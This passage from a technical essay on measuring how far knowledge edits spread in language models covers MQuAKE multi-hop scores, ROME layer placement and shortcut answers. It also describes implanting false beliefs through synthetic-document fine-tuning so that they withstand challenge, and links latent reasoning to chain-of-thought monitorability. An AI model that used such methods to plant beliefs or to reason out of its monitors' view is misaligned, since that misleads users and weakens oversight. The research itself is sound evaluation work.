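Yang and colleagues measured the two effects separately on Llama-3-8B, with a task instruction in the prompt. Making the model continue from its own tokens lowered ROME's score from 93.0 to 85.1 per cent and MEMIT's from 90.7 to 78.6. In a further comparison, with another language model judging the answers, letting the edited model decide where to stop lowered ROME's score from 78.3 to 55.6 and MEMIT's from 70.4 to 52.9. For these two editors, stopping the model at the correct answer's length inflated scores more than supplying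 the correct tokens did. The experiments used questions about single facts, so they don't show how large the inflation would be on MQuAKE's chains.

Some recent work on MQuAKE, including *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), uses CounterFact's lenient rule, which requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. If the new answer has a probability of 10 per cent, the old one 5 per cent and a third answer 60 per cent, the edit passes, although the model would normally give the third answer.

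Huang and colleagues apply the same rule to 200 items from the repaired subset. Their method's lead over the strongest competitor, GLAME, grew from 6.3 per cent on chains of two facts to 9.4 on three and 15.8 on four. They take this as preliminary evidence that the method handles longer chains well. But these are relative gains on groups of 60 to 80 items, and every method also received the other edits along each chain. The gains don't show how often the edited model would produce the right answer.

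### Why four facts can be easier than three

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results by chain length from a stricter test in *EtCon*. Their method first fine-tunes selected layers on the new fact, embedded in the model's own reasoning. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward complete answers that state the fact correctly and don't contradict themselves. They applied edits one after another, let the models answer freely and had GPT-4.1 mark the answers. For MQuAKE, they used 1,000 single-edit items from the repaired subset. The table gives the percentages of correct answers. The unedited model is scored against the original answers. MMKE is a method that merges a fine-tuned model with the original.

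| Method | Edits recalled | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | n/a | 69.1 | 36.2 | 85.4 |
| EtCon | 54.1 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 33.3 |
| MMKE | 9.3 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 22.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 20.4 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 19.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| MEMIT | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Four-fact questions were easier than three-fact ones for both the unedited model and the model edited with EtCon. The repaired subset has only 51 four-fact items with a single edit, and the published percentages suggest that Li and colleagues used 48 of them. EtCon's score of 33.3 per cent would then mean 16 correct answers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 22 to 47 per cent. This interval is wide, but it lies above the 14.6 per cent for three-fact questions. Unedited GPT-J shows the same pattern, scoring 39.5, 31.1 and 52.4 per cent on chains of two,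 three and four facts.

Much of the pattern therefore comes from the questions. EtCon's scores are 35, 40 and 39 per cent of the unedited model's for chains of two, three and four facts. From the raw scores, reach appears to fall and then recover as chains get longer, but these percentages are almost level. The comparison is rough because the edited chains run through different facts from the original ones.

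The longest chains may be easier partly because of the filter on GPT-J's knowledge. A four-fact chain survived only if GPT-J knew all four facts, which would favour famous subjects. Answers to long chains may also be easier to guess, if many of them are continents or common languages. MMKE's results fit this second explanation, since the edited model recalled 9.3 per cent of the edits but answered 22.9 per cent of the four-fact questions correctly. Both explanations are guesses, and Li and colleagues don't discuss the reversal.

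Chain length is also a poor guide to inference distance once an item has several edits. Subtracting the number of edits from the number of facts in each chain gives these item counts for three versions of the benchmark:

| Inference distance | Original subset | Repaired subset | Compatible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,065 | 1,188 | 3,668 |
| 1 | 1,109 | 1,202 | 2,575 |
| 2 | 602 | 559 | 91 |
| 3 | 224 | 51 | 0 |

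Nearly four fifths of the repaired subset is at most one hop from the edits. The compatible set is the safest for testing many weight changes at once, but it has very few items two hops away and none at three. Removing conflicts also removed most of the long-distance probes, so the cleanest data can't show whether reach fades with distance.

Even at a fixed distance, accuracy depends on where in the chain the edit falls. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) divides two-fact questions into 240 that use the edited fact first and 359 that use it last. When the edited fact comes last, the answer is the object that the edit inserted, as in RippleEdits' compositionality II probes. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) finds that 241 of 300 two-fact test questions for a Qwen model end with the edited fact, and that plain fine-tuning gets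 between 81 and 89 per cent of those right. When an unedited fact follows the edited one, accuracy is about 30 per cent on all three models tested.

A test that isolates the effect of distance would have to lengthen the chain while holding constant the position of the edit, the type of answer and the unedited model's accuracy. One way would be to start from a single edit, add one fact at a time, as in the Messi example, and score the same questions before and after the edit.

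## Two-step questions: failure to combine facts or failure of the edit

A score from before the edit matters because a wrong answer one hop away has two possible causes. The edit may not have reached the question, or the model may be bad at combining two facts that it can recall separately. This second problem can make a reach curve fall even when nothing is wrong with the edit.

### A falling curve without any loss of reach

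Accuracy can fall with distance from the edited fact even when the edit worked perfectly. Suppose a model recalls any single fact, including the edited one, with probability 0.95 and joins any recalled fact to the next with probability 0.8, all independently. A question h hops from the edited fact needs h + 1 facts and h joins, so the model answers it correctly with probability 0.95^(h+1) × 0.8^h. Accuracy is then 0.95 at zero hops and about 0.72, 0.55 and 0.42 at one, two and three hops.

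With a faulty edit, the model might recall the new fact when asked for it directly but join it to the next fact only half as often, with probability 0.4. The edited fact comes first in the chain, as in the Messi example, so it takes part in only one join.

| Hops | Chain without an edit | Perfect edit | Faulty edit | Faulty edit ÷ chain without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
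| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The ratio in the last column shows that the whole loss occurs at the first join and does not grow with distance, even though the raw scores make the faulty edit seem to fade as distance increases.

### Why a fact learned alone may not work as a second step

That calculation assumes that the model can combine any unedited facts equally well. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows, using a small model trained from scratch, that this ability also depends on how the model learned each fact.

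Zhang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 random facts, making 40,000 facts that no model could have seen elsewhere. They trained the model on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-step questions. These questions used only 38,000 of the facts, called the practised facts here. The other 2,000, the isolated facts, appeared in training only on their own. They then tested the model on two-step questions that had not appeared in training. The table gives approximate accuracy after 3.5 million training steps.

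| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% |

The model knew every fact involved, and it could combine facts. It just couldn't use an isolated fact as the second step.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to the order in which the network computes the answer. Each token passes through the model's eight layers in turn. Attention lets the network use information from earlier tokens while processing a later one. A two-step question consists of three tokens: an entity, a first relation and a second relation. By the fifth layer, the model has worked out the intermediate entity and holds it at the position of the first relation. Layers six to eight then have to combine it with the second relation.

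To test this account, they blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, they blocked attention from the relation's position to the entity's position. Accuracy fell greatly when they did this in the lower layers, but only slightly in layers six to eight. For two-step questions, they blocked attention from the second relation's position to the position that holds the intermediate entity. Blocking the lower layers made almost no difference, but blocking layers six to eight reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

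The model looks up a single fact in its lower layers, and the upper layers only convert the answer into output. Training on that fact alone therefore doesn't train the upper layers to look it up. In a two-step question, the model needs the second fact after the lower layers have found the intermediate entity, when only the upper layers are left to look it up. The model can still retrieve practised facts at that point because the two-step training questions trained the upper layers to look them up too.

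Two further experiments support the explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, feeding them the internal signals for each entity and relation. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially without any new two-step examples. They also built a looped model, which passes its signals through the same layers twice, so whatever the layers learn about a fact is available on both passes. In their main comparison, it scored 97 per cent when only the second fact was isolated and 84 per cent when both were. An appendix reports about 60 per cent, rather than 84, for what seems to be a smaller version.

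An ordinary edit resembles an isolated fact, since the developer usually trains the model on the new fact by itself. If large models behaved in the same way, they could use an edited fact for the first step of a two-step question but not for the second. This wouldn't fit neatly as either a failure to combine facts or a failure of the edit, because the model can combine facts in general and gives the new answer when asked directly. An audit should count it as a loss of reach, because the new fact is less usable than the one it replaced.

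The limit seems to be less strict in large models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then tested them on two-step questions that they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training. An audit of a single edit needs only the second kind of combination. MQuAKE often requires more, since 1,907 of the 3,000 items in its original main subset contain at least two edits.

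### Where an edit sits in the network

ROME writes a fact into one layer, so a tester can move the edit to an earlier or later layer and see what changes. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* does this for GPT-J. It also tests each fact in the chain separately, so a reader can divide two-step accuracy by recall of the edited fact. All figures are percentages.

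| Edited layer | Edit comes first: recall | Two-step | Two-step ÷ recall | Edit comes second: recall | Two-step | Two-step ÷ recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 31 | 79.7 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 25 | 72.1 | 6.7 | 9 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 20 | 52.6 | 8.9 | 17 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 10 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 36 |

An early edit works better when the edited fact is the first step of the question, and a late edit works better when it is the second, as Zhang and colleagues' explanation would predict. The raw scores greatly understate the advantage of late edits because ROME is bad at making them. After an edit at layer 20, the model recalls the new fact only 28.1 per cent of the time when asked a rephrased question.

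*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* reaches a similar diagnosis. When a question names its subject only indirectly, as in "the country that is home to Messi's club", models tend to retrieve the fact from deeper layers than they use for a direct question. The paper's method therefore edits both shallow and deep layers, using multi-step prompts. This raises scores on multi-step questions, but the prompts also train the edit on the form of question used in the test.

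When ROME edited only layer 5 of GPT-J, average two-step accuracy was 16.1 per cent. Copying the edit into six layers raised accuracy to 31.6 per cent, but lowered the CounterFact specificity score, which measures whether neighbouring facts stay unchanged, from 76.3 to 17.0.

When the edited fact comes first, the model sometimes gives the intermediate answer, such as a club when the question asks for a country. This error comes from neither a missing fact nor a failure to combine facts. After edits to layer 5, the model got 85 two-step questions right. When the testers excluded the intermediate answer from its output, the total rose to 121. The same correction raised the unedited model's total only from 121 to 125. The edited model could often reach the right answer but gave the inserted object instead.

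The evidence from other editing methods is mixed. With plain fine-tuning, as the previous section described, models did far better when the edited fact came last. But they can score well on such questions by repeating the inserted object, so this is weak evidence that they reached the fact through the intermediate step.

### Right answers by the wrong route

A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without combining facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and Johansson's name appears near those words in many texts that have nothing to do with the Olympics. A model may have memorized that association, or may guess a country that often hosts the Games.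 To exclude such shortcuts, Yang and colleagues removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

Shortcuts can raise a model's score before an edit and lower it afterward. In training data that ends in 2022, Messi's name often appears near "Paris", so a model may correctly name the capital of his club's country without using the club or the country to get there. After an edit that moves him to a club in another country, the same association still produces "Paris", which is now wrong. The edit may have reached everything the model infers from Messi's club and left only this memorized association, which never depended on the club.

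Path-checking scores try to exclude lucky answers by looking at the steps. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *PokeMQA*, prompt the model to divide the question into smaller ones and write down an answer to each. Their hop-wise accuracy counts a question as correct only if every intermediate answer matches the expected chain. These are the percentages when they applied one item's edits at a time:

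| Test set | Method and model | Correct final answer | Correct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-T | MeLLo, Llama 2 7B | 97.7 | 0.2 |
| MQuAKE-T | MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 88.1 | 52.8 |
| MQuAKE-T | PokeMQA, Llama 2 7B | 75.4 | 60.4 |
| Main subset | Fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B | 28.2 | 7.3 |
| Main subset | MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| Main subset | ROME, Llama 2 7B | 13.1 | 5.4 |

Plain fine-tuning scores almost twice as high as MEMIT on final answers, but the two are nearly level on correct paths. MeLLo drops the most, from 97.7 to 0.2. Gu and colleagues attribute this drop to shortcut patterns in the model's reasoning, and note that the weaker Llama 2 got more final answers right than GPT-3.5. MQuAKE-T makes shortcuts easier because its 1,868 items depend on only 96 edits.

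But because the score requires a correct path, a model that skips an obvious step gets no credit even if its reasoning is sound, so part of the gap may reflect failure to follow the format. The score also can't check answers that a model gives immediately, without written steps. And a model may write a correct path after settling on the answer in some other way.

### How well current models combine facts without writing

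Models differ widely in how well they combine facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses perhaps the simplest possible test. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says which of them shares a birth year with each of three other people, and asks when one of the second three was born. The prompt contains every fact needed, so the test doesn't depend on memory. Most of the models scored close to the one-third expected from guessing among the three years, even with eight billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text. The best models reached about 50 per cent, but lost most of their advantage when the prompt also included 500 tokens of background text.

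Frontier models do much better, even when they have to recall the facts themselves. A typical question is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of such questions when they chained two facts and 34 per cent when they chained three. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 per cent, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7 and 3.9 per cent. All three models were at or near chance on questions that chained four facts.

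OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further, with a series of questions that lengthens a single chain step by step. This is close to the test that MQuAKE lacks. In the shortest version, the model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in that person's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description that the model has to work out. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

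| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 30% | 100% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 0% | 70% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at one question, so the exact values mean little. But Astra's scores follow the curve a reader would expect from an edit whose effect fades with distance, even though nobody edited these models between the questions.

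OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written steps to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity, meaning that the base model predicts text more accurately. Astra may have benefited from both. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) says Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, the design that let Zhang and colleagues' small model use isolated facts as second steps. If the report is right, edits might spread further in Astra than in an ordinary model of equal ability, but no experiment here tests that.

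Most editing studies use models with one to eight billion parameters, which have the most difficulty combining facts. These models' raw scores at one or two hops are therefore a poor guide to how far the same edit would reach in a frontier model.

### Running the probes with and without written reasoning

Writing out the intermediate answer turns a two-step question into two single-step ones. The second fact no longer has to be available in the upper layers, because the intermediate answer is now text that the model processes from the first layer. Written reasoning should therefore help an edited fact more than an old one, and the early MQuAKE results in the previous section fit that prediction. As a share of the unedited model's score, ROME's score rose from 0.18 without written reasoning to 0.43 with it, and MEMIT's rose from 0.19 to 0.29.

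An audit should run each probe with and without written reasoning. The score with reasoning shows what users of a reasoning model will probably get, while the score without it shows how far the change has spread within a single pass through the network. If the model is right only when it writes out its reasoning, it can use the new fact but doesn't combine it with the other fact internally. If it is wrong both ways despite recalling each fact separately, its written steps usually show where the error occurred, such as a return to Messi's old club. If it is right only when it answers immediately, a shortcut is a likely explanation.

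Testers also need to define "without written reasoning" precisely. Letting Gemini 3 Pro count to 300 before answering raised its score on two-fact questions from 46 to 60 per cent, although the numbers contain no information about the question. The prompt and any filler text must therefore be identical before and after the intervention. Some services don't let users switch reasoning off, so testers have to check that the model returned no reasoning.

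### Three controls

As a basic precaution, auditors should ask the model for each fact in the chain separately, before and after the intervention. If the model doesn't know that Inter Miami is in the United States, its answer about the club's country can't be used to judge the edit. They should test the edited fact with new wording, since the ROME results show that recall can depend heavily on phrasing.

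A second control is a set of untouched chains with the same number of facts, similar relations and equally famous subjects. These show whether the intervention has damaged the model's general ability to combine facts. Suppose accuracy on the untouched chains falls from 60 to 45 per cent and the edited chains score 30 per cent. That score is half of the untouched chains' accuracy before the intervention, but two thirds of their accuracy after it. The difference is general damage and belongs under spillover.

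The remaining control is to divide accuracy after the edit by accuracy before it. On MQuAKE, unedited GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of the original questions correctly, and the model edited with ROME scored 7.4 per cent. The ratio is about 0.18, which is still low, but the raw score alone understates the edit's effect.

Shortcuts bias this share downwards. If 20 of GPT-J's 40.5 percentage points came from memorized associations between the ends of the chains, those associations would lead to the old answers and couldn't help after the edit. The fair comparison would then be 7.4 ÷ 20.5, or 0.36. Lucky guesses and copied objects bias the share upwards. If they supplied 3 of the 7.4 points, the share would be 4.4 ÷ 40.5, or 0.11. Both adjustments are invented, but they show that the figure of 0.18 could be too low by a factor of two. Choosing chains whose ends rarely appear together in text reduces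 the bias from shortcuts.

When the model chooses from a short list of answers, the tester should subtract the score expected from guessing from the scores before and after the edit, then divide. With three options, a fall from 50 to 40 per cent gives a share of 0.4 (6.7 points above chance divided by 16.7), compared with 0.8 without the correction. If the score before the edit is barely above chance, the denominator is too small for the share to be reliable. Such a probe can't measure reach, and the audit should report it as uninformative instead of recording a zero.

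## False facts implanted with synthetic documents

Editing methods such as ROME insert one fact, and the model has to infer its consequences. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the generated documents often state some of a claim's consequences alongside the claim itself. This should help the change spread, but it also makes the spread harder to measure, because a question that looks far from the claim may be close to something in the documents.

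In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how closely a false claim implanted this way behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They call this belief depth and divide it into three parts: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps to the claim when challenged (robustness), and whether its internal signals for the claim resemble its signals for true statements. Here, saying that a model "believes" a claim means only that it answers and acts as if the claim were true.

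### Twenty-four false claims

One of the 24 claims is that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) and using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible a model should find them. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

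| Class | Claims | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Basic knowledge contradicts it |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | It sounds plausible, but closer inspection contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | Some news reports contradict it |
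| After the cutoff | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing contradicts it |

The published list has at least one error. An entry in the last class describes the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota state lawmakers, which really happened. The entry seems to give the true version of the event instead of the false one the team implanted.

Each claim starts as a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasoning and possible implications. Slocum and colleagues include the implications because the claim alone doesn't determine what else is true in that world. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, either the length of the year changes or something else keeps it the same. Hase and colleagues raised the same problem about editing bare triples.

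A language model then proposes kinds of document, proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for roughly $80. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, with a separate run for each claim. They also started every synthetic document with a short tag that the model reads but is not trained to produce. Without the web pages and the tag, the trained model brings up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

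The number of documents matters most for the least plausible claims. Models usually start to believe a claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. One egregious claim concerns a supposedly common code comment that tells reviewers to skip whatever follows. Cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the number of training steps held constant, lowered belief in this claim from 80 to 50 per cent but only slightly lowered belief in the more plausible claims.

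Slocum and colleagues compared this training with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) for each claim and used the most convincing one. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence claims and rewrote each as an edit that replaces one object with another, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

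### Recipes, safety rules and repair bills

The three tests of generality are roughly in order of increasing distance from the claim. A downstream task is a job in which the claim matters indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a sample recipe. A causal implication question is about a direct consequence of the claim but doesn't mention the claim itself, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. A Fermi estimate is a back-of-the-envelope calculation of a quantity that would differ if the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

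Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the world or the true one. The paper plots the resulting scores as bars without exact figures, but the pattern is clear:

| Method | Downstream tasks | Causal implications and Fermi estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | High, except for egregious claims | The model often applies the claim |
| AlphaEdit | Low | Low |
| Synthetic documents | High, except for egregious claims | The model often applies the claim |

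For claims about events after the training cutoff, even the unmodified model often favoured the false version, since nothing in its training contradicted it. High scores on these claims are therefore weak evidence of what training on the synthetic documents did. Across all 24 claims, the probability the unmodified model assigned to the false answer explained about 60 per cent of the variation in most measures of success.

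AlphaEdit failed even though it also received the implications, as separate edits. Adding more rewordings of each edit did not consistently help. Part of the problem was the format, because AlphaEdit works best with short subjects and objects. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but a longer one blurs the internal signal that the editor needs. The result shows that AlphaEdit, which was built for single facts, does badly at the harder task of implanting narratives.

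Prompting did about as well as training on documents, even though it changes no weights. So a high generality score isn't enough to show that training changed what the model believes.

### Why the three tests are not a scale of distance

Nobody counted the hops in these questions, and a test's name doesn't reliably show how many it takes. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reused the three tests with new claims, including one that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. Its sample Fermi question asks how many metres above sea level Canada's capital sits, which takes one extra fact, that the Himalayas are high. Its sample causal question asks for the highest national capital in North America, which also requires the altitude of Mexico City, so it is further from the false claim than the Fermi question.

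The scores aren't comparable between tests either, because the judge's instructions differ. In the causal test, an answer that mentions neither version of the facts usually counts as agreement with the true one. In the Fermi test, it counts as ambiguous, and Slocum and colleagues drop ambiguous answers. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers rely on 450°F, 20 rely on 350°F and 60 mention no temperature. The causal rule gives a score of 20 per cent, and the Fermi rule gives 50 per cent because only 40 answers remain. A curve through the two scores would rise with distance even though the answers were the same. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this by dividing by all pairs of claims and questions.

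The Fermi rule also counts mentions of the claim, whether or not the claim affects the estimate. One implanted claim is that traders unconsciously favour prices that follow ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. For one test question, the models had to estimate how much tuition revenue universities in the north-eastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model cited the claim and estimated $23.0 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit didn't mention it and estimated $23.4 million. The model trained on documents cited it at length and estimated $66 million, including $12.7 million for research partnerships, which weren't part of the question.

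Single answers like these vary by chance, so they can't show how the claim affects the estimate. A better test would collect many estimates from each model and compare the distributions. It would also detect a model whose estimates shift without any mention of the claim, a case the present rule discards as ambiguous.

### Counting from the nearest document

The Fibonacci claim also shows that the number of hops depends on where counting starts. Its universe context adds that high-frequency trading firms have built the traders' habit into their algorithms, and that one hedge fund improved its predictions by 23 per cent this way. One downstream task is to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm. This task is at least one hop from the core claim, because the model has to add that a predictable habit is worth modelling, but zero hops from the context, which already describes firms modelling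 it.

The 40,000 documents make such overlaps more likely. For the cake claim, one generated document might be a trade magazine article about bakeries having to replace their ovens more often. A model trained on it could estimate a maintenance budget without inferring anything about heat and wear. The answer would seem to show that the training reached several hops from the claim, when the model was only recalling a document.

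An audit should therefore measure distance from the nearest statement in the training documents, since only that distance can show how much the model inferred. The distance from the core claim is still worth recording because it shows how far the developer extended the change, whether through the documents or through the model's inferences.

Slocum and colleagues do not report comparing the test questions with the documents or deliberately keeping any implications out of the documents. Their closest experiment varies the number of different prompts used to generate the documents while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. At one extreme, all the documents are paraphrases of the universe context. More variety made little difference to scores on direct questions about the claim but greatly improved the scores for generality.

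They conclude that varied documents make the model integrate the claim into its existing knowledge. That may be right, and would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model has trouble combining facts it has learned only in isolation. But varied documents also cover more of the situations in the test questions, which would raise the scores without any deeper integration, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

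Some results are harder to explain by overlap. For example, after training on the inverse cube law, a model used it to estimate the chances of finding planets around other stars. The models also kept to the implanted claims when answering in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every training document was in English. But the translated questions asked about the claims directly, so these results show reach across languages, not across inferences.

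A developer could separate inference from recall by listing a claim's implications before generating any documents and withholding some of them from the universe context. The model that writes the documents may add the withheld implications anyway, so the developer would then have to search the finished documents and remove any document that states one. Probes about the withheld implications would measure inference, while probes about the included ones would measure recall.

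### Belief under challenge

The robustness tests keep the question close to the claim and put more pressure on the model to reject it. In one, the system prompt tells the model that its developers have just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, the model has to find the errors in a text that supports the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argues against the claim over four turns.

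Prompting and AlphaEdit failed these tests, while models trained on synthetic documents retained all but the least plausible claims. In the debate about the Kansas vote, the trained model kept defending the false result with invented details about rural turnout, while the prompted model ended by apologizing and admitting that its account was "indeed problematic".

A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Two probes at the same inference distance can therefore give different results if one only requires the model to use a claim and the other draws attention to it.

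Written reasoning helped models combine facts in the earlier two-step tests. Here it could have helped them notice contradictions, but it rarely did. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, then let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and instructed it to look for conflicts with other facts. The model's belief in the claims hardly changed, and it switched position during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

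External evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, belief in the false one fell substantially. But for most classes of claim, a search that returned the false account shifted the unmodified model toward it about as much. The drop therefore reflects how strongly models follow authoritative text in their context, and is weak evidence that the implanted belief was shallow.

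Prompting scored well on distant inferences but badly when the model was challenged, so an audit that measured only inference distance would have rated it as highly as training on documents. An auditor could tell the two apart by running the same probes twice, once normally and once with an instruction to doubt recent training.

### Signals inside the model

A model might learn to assert a claim while still representing it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal signals. Researchers usually call these classifiers linear probes, but "probe" can also mean a test question.

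The first set of classifiers was trained on 200 statements about unrelated subjects. An implanted claim passed if the classifier labelled it true and the real fact false. Most claims passed, whether implanted by training on documents or by prompting, but the most egregious ones did not. Since the model abandoned the prompted beliefs when challenged, passing this test alone isn't strong evidence of belief.

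The stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in it and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained each classifier on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The classifiers recognized most of the false claims as false. But when the claims came from synthetic documents, the classifiers missed all the false ones about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

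A model may believe an implanted claim even when a classifier can detect it. The synthetic documents use words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the classifier may pick up this difference in wording rather than any sign of falsehood.

These tests cover only the claim itself, but the method could extend to its consequences. *What happens when you train models on false facts* uses classifiers to test whether an implanted belief changes neighbouring ones. For instance, a model trained to believe in a new planet might also assign a higher probability to astronomers soon revising their textbooks. The post also reports that training on false facts made true and false statements in general harder to separate using the model's internal signals.

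### Treating invented entities as real

Slocum and colleagues tested for one kind of spillover, whether models bring up the implanted claim where it doesn't belong. One claim exaggerates the trial results of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. They asked questions at three semantic distances from it, the farthest being how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Models trained without the web pages and tags mentioned the subject of their claim much more often than the unmodified model did. Adding them reduced this, especially for distant questions, but didn't eliminate it.

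In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with documents that describe behaviours, such as concern for animal welfare or self-promotion, instead of documents that assert false facts. These documents also mention invented companies and people, which the model learns to treat as real. After training, the model began to treat other invented things as real too, including some unrelated to the documents, an effect the researchers call reality drift.

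To measure this, they assembled about 150 entities of three kinds. Some are real, such as penicillin, and others are well-known fictions, such as the Millennium Falcon. The rest are names they made up and could not find on the web, such as the supposed drug tavoxidine. They asked questions like "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?" and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Averaging over several wordings gave each entity a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly the model's answers favored "real". The separation is the average score of the real entities minus the average score of the made-up ones, and reality drift is how much the separation shrinks during training.

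These are the averages for four behaviours on Qwen3-14B. Grafting is a second training procedure that Nutter and colleagues propose. The last column is a score for how clearly the model shows the behaviour the documents describe.

| Model | Belief in the documents' own inventions | Real minus made-up | Real minus fictional | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25.1 | 87.4 | 84.8 | 24.5 |
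| Ordinary training | 95.1 | 31.4 | 38.6 | 60.9 |
| Grafting | 98.1 | 69.7 | 63.0 | 53.6 |

Ordinary training reduced the model's 87.4-point separation by 56 points. The model's estimate of the chance that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, was real rose from 3 to 53 per cent, and its estimate for Harry Potter rose from 1 to 55 per cent. Separation fell similarly for classifiers on the model's internal signals, from 30.0 to 9.7 points.

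No chain of inference leads from documents about animal welfare to the existence of Harry Potter, so no probe built from the target's consequences could reveal the error. Semantic distance may do slightly better, since a made-up company resembles the inventions in the documents, and the model may have learned to treat any unfamiliar name as real. But Harry Potter is neither unfamiliar nor similar to anything in the documents. An audit therefore needs general checks of this kind, and should ideally also search for effects nobody predicted.

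### Learning the update before the model becomes an assistant

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant by post-training it with examples, preferences and rewards. Synthetic documents resemble the text from the first stage, but researchers usually train the finished assistant on them. Nutter and colleagues suspect that this interferes with what the model learned in post-training.

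The cleanest alternative is to train the base model on the documents and then repeat the whole of post-training, which is slow and expensive. Grafting approximates this in two steps. The developer trains the base model on the documents and records the resulting change in its weights, Δ. The developer then adds Δ to the weights of the existing assistant:

θ(grafted) = θ(assistant) + Δ = θ(base) + Δ + [θ(assistant) − θ(base)]

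The term in square brackets is the change that post-training made. Grafting adds together two changes that the developer obtained separately from the same base model, on the assumption that neither would have been very different if the other had been present.

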